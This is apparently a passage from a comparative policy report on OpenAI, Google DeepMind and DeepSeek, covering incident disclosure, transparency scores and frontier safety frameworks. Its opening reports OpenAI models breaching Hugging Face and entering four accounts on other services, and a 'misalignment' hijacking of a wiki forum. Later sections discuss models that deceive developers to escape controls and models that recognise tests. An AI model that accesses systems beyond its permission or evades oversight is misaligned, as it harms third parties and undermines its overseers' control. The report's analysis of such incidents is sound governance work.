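Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, describes how the attack was disclosed. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. It revealed that its models had entered four accounts on other online services during the attack, and later published a technical report with a plan to prevent a repeat. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI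 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI was less forthcoming about a similar incident, which it called a "misalignment". Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company was slow to disclose it. It is fair to criticize the delay, but a delay can't prove the motive implied by "hid" in the title.

The next table sorts other serious cases by what is established and what is still alleged. It draws mostly on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June 2026.

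| Case | Established | Alleged | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Adam Raine | He told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts before his death in April 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to his death, and OpenAI knowingly removed safeguards | Denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death |
| OpenAI: fatal overdose in Texas | A couple has sued over the death of their 19-year-old son | ChatGPT told him a dangerous mix of drugs was safe | ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and OpenAI has since updated that version |
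| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | OpenAI banned the attacker's account eight months before eight people died | Twelve employees wanted to warn the police, and the company refused | The account had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised and promised changes |
| OpenAI: Florida State University shooting | Florida opened a criminal investigation | ChatGPT gave the gunman significant advice | ChatGPT gave facts available elsewhere and is not responsible |
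| Google: Character.AI | The parties settled five lawsuits in 2026 | A chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old's suicide, and Google helped to create it | Character.AI is a separate company that designed its own models |
| Google: Jonathan Gavalas | He died in October 2025, and his father sued | Gemini drew him into an imagined romance and drove him to suicide | Gemini told him it was AI and often referred him to a crisis line |
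| DeepSeek: exposed database | Researchers at the security company Wiz found over a million records open to anyone in 2025, including users' chats | Nothing further | None, though the database was closed within about 30 minutes |

None of the wrongful-death claims in the table has led to a finding against OpenAI or Google. A settlement isn't an admission, and it means no court will test the evidence.

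The law requires companies to report only some of these cases. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so probably only the fourth could apply. OpenAI said in its 2026 survey answers that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

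### Why reporting more incidents can look worse

Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. The first detects 15 and publishes 12, while the second detects five and publishes one. The two are equally safe and the first is far more honest, but counting public incidents makes it look twelve times as dangerous. If customers and regulators then punish it, both companies will learn to look less hard for incidents and publish fewer of them.

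The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and February 2026, one from Google and none from DeepSeek. The longer list of cases against OpenAI can't show that its models are more dangerous than DeepSeek's, because OpenAI publishes more about misuse, ChatGPT's huge number of users creates more opportunities for harm, and American lawsuits reveal cases that might stay private in China. OpenAI's reporting doesn't clear it either, since a company can report a failure honestly and still have been careless.

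The companies can be compared more fairly by who discovered each incident, how long the company took to disclose it, and what it changed. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI does badly on discovery, because the victim went public before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, but better on disclosure and changes. Outsiders also discovered DeepSeek's exposed database. DeepSeek fixed the problem quickly but never replied to the researchers who had warned it.

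### Answers to the ethics questions

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses does the company rule out? | **Specific.** Its usage policies name banned uses, and it can withdraw access. It has also published three limits on its Pentagon work. Outside checks on the classified work are missing. | **Partial.** Google has a list of prohibited uses for customers, but its AI Principles no longer rule out any application for the company itself. | **Partial.** Its terms cover self-harm and hateful content. Limits on its own conduct are missing, and it can't withdraw downloaded weights. |
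| What is its record against those limits? | **Specific.** There are dated incidents, lawsuits and military contracts, mostly with replies. Courts have not settled the wrongful-death claims. | **Specific.** Its military contracts, the deleted pledges and the lawsuits are on record, with replies. Courts have not settled the Gavalas claim. | **Partial.** The exposed database is well documented. The US claims about military support and distillation lack public proof, and DeepSeek has not answered the military claim. |

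## Transparency about how models are built and used

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Google 41 points out of 100, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32. The average for all 13 companies was also 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek is smaller than the average gain companies made by responding to their draft scores, so it is weak evidence of a real difference in transparency.

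OpenAI and DeepSeek also differ more than their similar totals suggest. Wan and colleagues found that the two got the same mark on only 53 of the 100 indicators. Given their totals of 35 and 32, this means both earned a point on just ten indicators, OpenAI alone on 25 and DeepSeek alone on 22. If they had disclosed the same numbers of items at random, they would have about as many in common. Google and OpenAI are much more alike, with the same mark on 78 indicators.

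### Results by dimension

The index reports 89 of its indicators in 15 dimensions. Most dimensions have only four or five indicators, so a single point can change a company's score on that dimension by 20 or 25 percentage points.

| Dimension | Indicators | DeepSeek (R1) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 17% | 33% | 8% | 31% |
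| Data properties | 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 9 | 44% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Model information | 4 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Model access | 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks | 5 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
| Release | 8 | 63% | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| Usage data | 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Impact | 7 | 0% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
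| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 0% | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Model behaviour policy | 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

DeepSeek is best at disclosing what its models are made of, while OpenAI does best on testing and on what it does after release. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for post-deployment monitoring, which covers rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for outside researchers and reports of misuse. One of those points was for describing its reward scheme in detail.

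DeepSeek scored zero on downstream mitigations because it disclosed no protections for businesses that build on its model. Meta also released its flagship model's weights and scored 80 percent, so open weights don't excuse DeepSeek's lack of disclosure.

DeepSeek earned only one point on risks, for a list that includes invented answers, privacy, copyright and bias. OpenAI earned three, partly because it published risk results when it released o3. In the release category, DeepSeek missed a point for a protocol on replacing old versions of a model, which would have helped V4 Pro's API customers in September 2026.

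### Training data

Of the three companies, only DeepSeek disclosed how much training data it used. It trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Stanford CRFM's report, it then used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to turn V3 into R1. Asked how much data it used, Google answered "We do not disclose this." OpenAI gave no figure either.

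DeepSeek also said that it had raised the share of mathematics and programming in its training data and added languages beyond English and Chinese, but it gave no proportions. OpenAI and Google gave no breakdown by language. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Swahili or Greek text any of these models was trained on, and knowing this would help explain poor answers in those languages.

Small differences in what a company discloses about data filtering can decide whether it scores a point. DeepSeek described automatic filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement, plus manual checks for bias. It earned points for its methods and their purpose, but not for technique, because it didn't explain how the filters work. OpenAI mentioned "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" and some tools for blocking harmful material, but Stanford CRFM's scorers found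 no substantive information in these statements.

Google scored highest of the three on data acquisition, with four of 12 points. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* credits the company for explaining how websites can opt out, where account holders can learn that Google trains on their data, and which Gemini models generated artificial training data and why. But Google failed the basic question of how it acquires data, because it said it used "most of these industry methods" and introduced its list with "for example", so the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Publishers can therefore find out how to keep a website out of Gemini's training data, but not whether the site is already in it.

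### Computing power and architecture

DeepSeek's papers let an outsider reconstruct the training of R1 in some detail. The main stage of V3's training took about 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. R1 and an experimental predecessor took about 12 more days on 512 chips. DeepSeek reported a total of 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, and its figures for R1 add about 147,000.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, those figures come to $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. The scorers gave DeepSeek no point for cost because these sums cover only computing. The sums also leave out experiments done before the training runs. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor guide to what a rival would have to spend to build an equally good model from scratch.

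Google earned its only compute point for saying that it trains on its own machines, and OpenAI earned no compute points. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider in 2024 but withheld the name a year later, although its partnership with Microsoft was public.

The gap on architecture is just as wide. DeepSeek disclosed that R1 has 671 billion parameters and derives from V3, and it published a configuration file detailed enough for others to rebuild the design. It released code for running the model but not for training it. Google and OpenAI scored zero on model information. Customers could find out that Gemini 2.5 accepts text, images, audio and video and replies in text, but not how large it is.

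### Energy use

None of the three companies disclosed the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training its model, according to Stanford HAI. Outsiders can estimate the energy for R1 from its 2.9 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 700 watts, the rating Meta gives for the closely related H100, training would have used about 2 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. That is roughly what 200 American homes use in a year. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for o3 or Gemini 2.5 without knowing their chip-hours.

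Google estimated in August 2025 that a median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Per-prompt figures like this leave out training, as Wan and colleagues point out, and nobody can calculate total energy use from them without knowing how many prompts people send.

In its response to the index, Google said that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. If another firm runs a company's machines, the company can still earn the point by stating which figures it lacks as a result. OpenAI could perhaps have used this rule for the computing it rented, but it marked energy, carbon and water as "Not disclosed".

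### Usage figures and system prompts

Twelve indicators cover usage data and impact, including how much people use the model, in which countries, and which companies and governments are its largest customers. Google and OpenAI earned two points each, and DeepSeek earned none. OpenAI's one point for usage data was for its policy on keeping and deleting data, which doesn't show what people do with o3.

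The companies have published more about their products than about individual models. In September 2025 OpenAI released a study of ChatGPT conversations, written with academic economists. It reported about 700 million weekly users that July and found that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that the Gemini app had over 650 million monthly users. DeepSeek once published traffic figures for V3 and R1, covering one day in late February 2025, when the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

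OpenAI's study is by far the most informative of these because it covers what users wanted and how many there were. But it can't show how much of the activity involved o3, or whether people used a new model's riskier abilities differently from those of older models. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that information is increasingly shared in private under new laws and voluntary commitments.

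A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. Changing it can quickly alter a chatbot's tone or how it treats a subject, without any new training. Disclosure of the system prompt is one of the index's four indicators for model behaviour policy. All three companies earned three points on that dimension, so the score doesn't show which of them disclosed a prompt.

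DeepSeek said on R1's download page that its app used no system prompt, and gave the templates it added for uploaded files and web searches. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It helps readers judge what OpenAI intends, but it isn't the system prompt ChatGPT uses on a given day. Users sometimes get a chatbot to recite its instructions, but they can't confirm that the result is complete or even real.

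### Reasons for withholding

Google gave the index fuller reasons than OpenAI did for withholding information. It argued that detailed reports on training data would help attackers "poison" the data by planting material that makes a model misbehave. It also said that disclosing the number of calculations and parameters, combined with other details, could let competitors work out its methods.

The risk of poisoning is a serious argument for withholding a list of websites, because an attacker who knew that Google would return to a small site could try to tamper with it. The argument is much weaker for the total amount of text or the share in each language, and Google gave no reason for withholding those. Despite security concerns, Google described how it protects its weights from theft in enough detail to earn a point.

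The risk of lawsuits is another likely reason. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and a published list of books or news sites could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Reporting a model's risks could also help someone who later sues over harm. Good test scores don't create this legal risk and help sell the product, which may be why 12 of the 13 companies published capability results but only four published risk results at release.

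Some of the reasons are more mundane. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, point out that good documentation takes staff time and needs cooperation between teams with other priorities. Outsiders also have few practical ways to check it, so a company faces few consequences for doing it badly.

These pressures are all real, but many companies that face them behave quite differently. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing and other inputs. The comparison is slightly unfair because IBM gives away less by disclosing and gains more. It put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses, which want to know about legal risks before they buy.

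DeepSeek is a better test of whether trade secrecy explains nondisclosure, because it competes directly with OpenAI and Google. It published the number of chips, the training time and the amount of data it used, all of which OpenAI and Google withheld. Its openness about architecture is less impressive, since people need those details to run the model. But they don't need to know how long training took, and DeepSeek published that anyway, so trade secrecy can't fully explain why OpenAI and Google withheld it.

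OpenAI's record also suggests that its limited disclosure is a choice. For GPT-4, it described how human reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans repeat offenders. For o3, it disclosed only that the model can refuse to use its image tool for a forbidden request. OpenAI's total score fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Harder questions probably explain some of that drop, but not why OpenAI stopped disclosing kinds of information it had previously made public.

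### What the 2026 documents change

Wan and colleagues expected the EU's mandatory summaries of training data to raise scores. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 2 July, shows that the improvement can be modest. It covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but does not name Gemini 4.

When asked on the form to list large public datasets, Google answered that they include data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", but named none. It gave much the same answer when asked for the most relevant website domains it had crawled. It said that the private datasets it obtained without a commercial licence from the rights holder cover subjects such as scientific reasoning and mathematics, and that none are publicly known.

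Google was more forthcoming about user data. It named conversations in the Gemini app as a source of training data, whereas in 2025 it had declined to identify its sources of usage data. It also disclosed that some data comes from its business operations or directly from its workforce. The form has a yes-or-no box for most of the data acquisition methods the index lists, so a completed form might well earn the point on acquisition methods that all three companies missed.

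The form's size ranges are so broad that even a conscientious company can't tell the public much by filling them in. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek published a much more precise figure for V3 before disclosure was required.

Mamirov and colleagues examined newer model documentation in late 2025, though their review of frontier models left out DeepSeek. They found that Gemini 3's documentation had sections on training data, architecture and sustainability, while GPT-5's had the most extensive safety evaluations. That fits OpenAI's pattern in the index. But a sustainability section may contain very little, and energy use makes up only 1 percent of the total in their automated scoring, in which three language models vote on how complete each item is.

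Some of the 2025 findings have held up. DeepSeek still discloses the size of its models, as it did for V4.1 Flash in September 2026, and still releases the weights. Google still described its data in general terms in July 2026. The individual scores, such as OpenAI's zero for compute, are for models that have since been replaced. They are best read as a guide to each company's habits, which can help a researcher decide where to look first in a new model's documents.

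### What open weights leave hidden

A company can release a model without disclosing its training data. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text, and the downloadable file contains only their final values, with no list of sources or record of which text changed which parameter. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens for every parameter, so the file couldn't hold most of that text word for word either.

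Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a long passage, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. But a model may have learned from a book it can't recite. These tests can therefore identify individual works, but they can't produce a full list of the training data or prove that a company excluded a particular work.

Anyone can download Google's Gemma 4, but Google's training summary for it describes the images, audio and video in the same words as the summary for the closed Gemini 3 models.

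Open weights make usage harder to measure. DeepSeek can't count every use of R1, because people can run downloaded copies on their own computers without reporting anything to the company. It could still publish usage figures for its own app and API, so open weights only partly explain why it doesn't.

Wan and colleagues found that companies with open flagship models scored higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. Those two averaged about 80 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30.

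### Answers to the transparency questions

The usage answers are partial because the published figures cover whole products or a single day, not how people use a particular flagship.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went into the model? | **Partial.** For o3, OpenAI gave broad kinds of data and the name of its crawler. The amounts of data and computing are missing. | **Partial.** For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google gave kinds of data and named Gemini app chats as a source. Named datasets and websites are missing, and the summary doesn't cover computing. | **Partial.** For R1, DeepSeek gave the amount of data, the number of chips and the training time. Named data sources are missing. |
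| How do people use it after release? | **Partial.** A 2025 study gives ChatGPT's users and their purposes. Figures for a flagship model are missing. | **Partial.** Alphabet has given user totals for the Gemini app. Purposes, countries and figures for a flagship model are missing. | **Partial.** DeepSeek published one day's traffic in 2025. Users, purposes and countries are missing. |

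## Safety documentation: frameworks and model reports

A safety framework describes what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, and is written before the test results are known. A model report gives the results for a particular model. OpenAI has had a framework since December 2023 and Google DeepMind since May 2024. DeepSeek published its first on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how the company applies it.

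### From a risk to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework names that risk, sets a threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become severe, and lists tests that show how close a model is to that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the weights. Somebody then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

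Twelve developers had published policies of this general kind by late 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the testing group METR, lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version in which, when a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection has to reach a matching one. For example, once a model could solve 60 percent of a set of virology problems, its safeguards might have to stop 99 percent of attempts to misuse that skill.

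Those numbers are invented, and real frameworks mostly use words like "severe" or "meaningful". These words leave room for judgement, and a company with a finished model and a launch date can usually find a reason to decide that the help its model gives falls short of "meaningful".

### Biological weapons in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could control laboratory equipment and make one with no human involved.

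OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because other chatbots have become much better since then. If the baseline moved with them, a new model could count as harmless just because its competitors were equally dangerous.

OpenAI tests models with automated question sets, then through slower work with experts. It records the results in a Capabilities Report and describes the protections, with evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and recommends a decision to OpenAI's leadership. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

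OpenAI first applied the High biology safeguards to a product in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but couldn't rule it out. This caution seems right because the threshold is so hard to measure. The most direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and see what they could do, but that would be slow and expensive, and couldn't be done safely with real pathogens.

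OpenAI's rule for Critical models now matters in practice because the company released GPT-6 Astra, which reached that level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI should have specified the Critical safeguards before the release. In August 2026, it announced that it would update the framework. Anyone checking whether OpenAI complied therefore needs to establish which version applied on the release date and what it required.

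OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the newer Frontier Governance Framework covers different risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle persuasion and manipulation through its terms of service and usage monitoring rather than through the Preparedness Framework. But the Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offence, loss of control and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped addressing manipulation.

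### The same risk at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1, the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 defined the level for CBRN weapons as the point at which a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

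Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 30 a year. Google would have to decide whether 20 more deaths a year counted as severe, while OpenAI would only have to decide whether the model's help to a novice was meaningful. Google's question is closer to what the public cares about, but answering it requires guessing how many people want to carry out such an attack and how many would succeed.

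Google's early-warning tests have an alert threshold set below the critical level so that there is time to prepare. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks. Google also says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and that a full assessment ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). An unnamed "governance function" makes that decision.

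Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, a stricter security standard called Level 2+, and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement. Version 3.1 was the first version that Google issued without a press release.

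### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek had previously published a general explanation of how its models work and how it trains them, which it presents partly as a way to reduce the risks of misuse. It may also have completed a frontier risk evaluation without releasing the results. Chang and Hsiao relay this claim in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, from a South China Morning Post report that cited unnamed sources. The evaluation's scope and date are unknown.

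DeepSeek's new document is a 12-page summary of a "systemic risk management policy". According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same four headings, although DeepSeek hasn't signed the EU code that OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy.

DeepSeek's thresholds depend on other companies' models. For each of the four risks, it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. A model below the open-weight leader is L1, and DeepSeek can release its weights through the normal procedure. A model that matches or beats the open-weight leader but not the closed models is L2. DeepSeek then has to analyse how close the model is to a "red line" (a level of danger it treats as unacceptable), put safeguards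 in place, and get approval from its ethics committee. A model that matches the leading closed models is L3, and DeepSeek can release its weights only if its internal records show a safety margin below the red line.

A model can be L1 for cyberattacks and L3 for biology, and the stricter rating governs the release of its weights. This is sensible, since averaging the ratings would make a mediocre model with one dangerous skill look harmless.

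DeepSeek also has to approve its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, because the weights don't include the filters on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will remove those filters and test every model again before offering the weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also describes the rule this way, whereas 程 lists this test only among the conditions for L2. The difference could matter for V4 Pro, which would probably be an L1 model throughout, because Concordia AI, a safety organisation that DeepSeek hired, found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested.

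DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek now has a published release procedure and a named body that can block some releases, so the governance answer on who can stop a release changes from "nothing found" to "partial". It is still unknown whether Liang Wenfeng can overrule the committee.

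| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Biological and chemical weapons | CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological risks |
| Threshold | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with 2021 tools | Added expected harm on a severe scale | Rank against the best open-weight and closed models, then distance from a red line |
| Test | Automated questions, then work with experts | Early-warning tests, then a full assessment | Tests of ability, of willingness to use it, and of safeguards |
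| Required safeguard | Protection against misuse and theft before release | Protection against misuse and theft, matched to the level | From L2, safeguards that preferably still work after download |
| Decision | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Unnamed governance function | Ethics committee, for weights at L2 or L3 |

DeepSeek can reasonably argue that a model adds little danger if anyone can already download one that gives better advice on pathogens. But the threshold rises with each more capable release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a biology test and DeepSeek has one that scores 55. DeepSeek's model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then releases the weights of a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 even though its capabilities haven't changed.

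DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The red lines could also act as a fixed limit, but only for models rated L2 or above. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders will therefore learn that a margin exists but may not learn its size.

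### Why the pledges to pause became weaker

OpenAI and Google DeepMind included pledges to pause in their first frameworks and have since weakened them. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Fortune reported that the 2025 revision let OpenAI consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This change is less serious than it sounds, because the old rule also allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if the safeguards were good enough. The new rule mostly rates capability and safeguards separately.

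The clause on competitors is more open to criticism. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to Fortune, this extends even to critical risk. Under OpenAI's own conditions, it must confirm that the risks really have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is that holding back a model protects few people once attackers have an equivalent.

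Google's first framework provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other protections, if a model reached the warning thresholds before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer with models at that level adopts them, and that its own adoption might therefore depend on what others do. This argument is reasonable for theft, for example, because protecting one company's weights achieves little if a spy can steal an equally dangerous model from another company.

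Every company can use this argument at once. OpenAI may relax its rules if Google does, Google may wait for OpenAI, and DeepSeek's L1 tier rises with the best open-weight model. A single careless release by a fourth company could loosen the rules at all three without any of them breaking its framework. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful protection against this, because it would at least let outsiders object.

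Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons, because outsiders who see only the new text can't tell whether the company learned something or became less willing to commit. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now has a section on how the company updates it and approves changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, called the new structure more sensible than the old one and praised its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI never specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

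A company with a weak pledge can still pause training. According to 刘, OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. According to 程, it announced a further slowdown two weeks later to work on alignment and the security of its weights. Both announcements are OpenAI's own accounts, and a pause can mean anything from an afternoon's delay to losing a lead over competitors. To judge this pause, outsiders would need to know which training run stopped, for how long, and which standard it had failed to meet.

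### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published a study that scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. DeepSeek wasn't included because it had no framework at the time.

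Scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to unsolved science. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices together would score 75 percent and the median was 20. Appointing an executive to take charge of risk requires no research, but only Anthropic described such a post in detail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored zero on that item.

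All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. For safeguards against loss of control, the frameworks often only described research the company hoped to do.

OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on transparency (75 percent to 25) but lower on sharing information with outside bodies (10 percent to 50). Their commitments probably explain the difference. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, which helps the public, while Google's framework provides for telling governments about a serious unmitigated risk. A journalist would reasonably prefer OpenAI's commitments and a regulator Google's, and averaging the two scores would hide that choice.

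SaferAI calculated these percentages using a model of risk management that its own staff helped develop, and other experts might weight the parts differently. The scores reflect whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The study predates Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so both companies could score higher now.

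### Model reports and their timing

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, while a model report describes what it did for a particular model. A reader should check when the report appeared, which tests the company ran, whether it explained its methods, which outsiders took part, and how it dealt with doubtful results.

Little of this is available for the current flagships. A search found no model report for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, and no risk results from DeepSeek for V4.1 Flash. OpenAI and Google may still have published reports that the search missed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. A missing report could therefore be a breach of the law, so alleging one would first require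 a thorough search and a question to the company.

Documents on earlier models are a better guide to what each company does when it reports:

| | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Google: Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek: V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Launch day, August 2025 | Model card on launch day, November 2025, with a separate framework report that month | Technical report with the April 2026 preview, outside risk assessment in late November |
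| Dangers tested | Biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control (all by Concordia AI) |
| Outside testers | METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, among others | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode | Concordia AI |
| Doubt stated | No definitive proof of High ability in biology, but treated as High | Reached the alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level | Frequent signs that the model recognised some tests as tests |

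Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is thorough about method. The testers ran V4 Pro with and without extra guardrails, compared it with its predecessor and three competitors' models, and checked their logs for refusals and shortcuts that could distort the scores. But the assessment appeared almost 15 weeks after the model's 13 August release. By then DeepSeek had moved its API customers to V4.1 Flash, so many of the people who might have used the assessment were no longer using V4 Pro. It also came too late to inform the decision to release V4 Pro, though it can inform the next release.

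DeepSeek publishes documentation for its models. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts V4 Pro, links to DeepSeek's model card and V4 technical report. Such documents can cover a model's size, design and performance very well and still omit biological weapons entirely. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of R1 in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, eight months after it released the model.

On testing without guardrails, DeepSeek's new rule requires more than Google had disclosed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails, to show their abilities more accurately. A model that refuses to discuss anthrax will fail an anthrax test even if it can provide dangerous information, and someone who gets past the refusal could still obtain that information.

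### Late reports at Google and OpenAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, and fuller details of the safety tests only in late April. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That was a poor excuse, because members of the public were already using the model, and Google had promoted its favourable test scores on the first day despite the experimental label.

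Google DeepMind's practice then improved, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. The staggered release of Gemini 4 Carbon raises a new question about when a model report is due. A report published with the public release would be on time for most purposes, but the cybersecurity defenders who got the model earlier would have used it without one.

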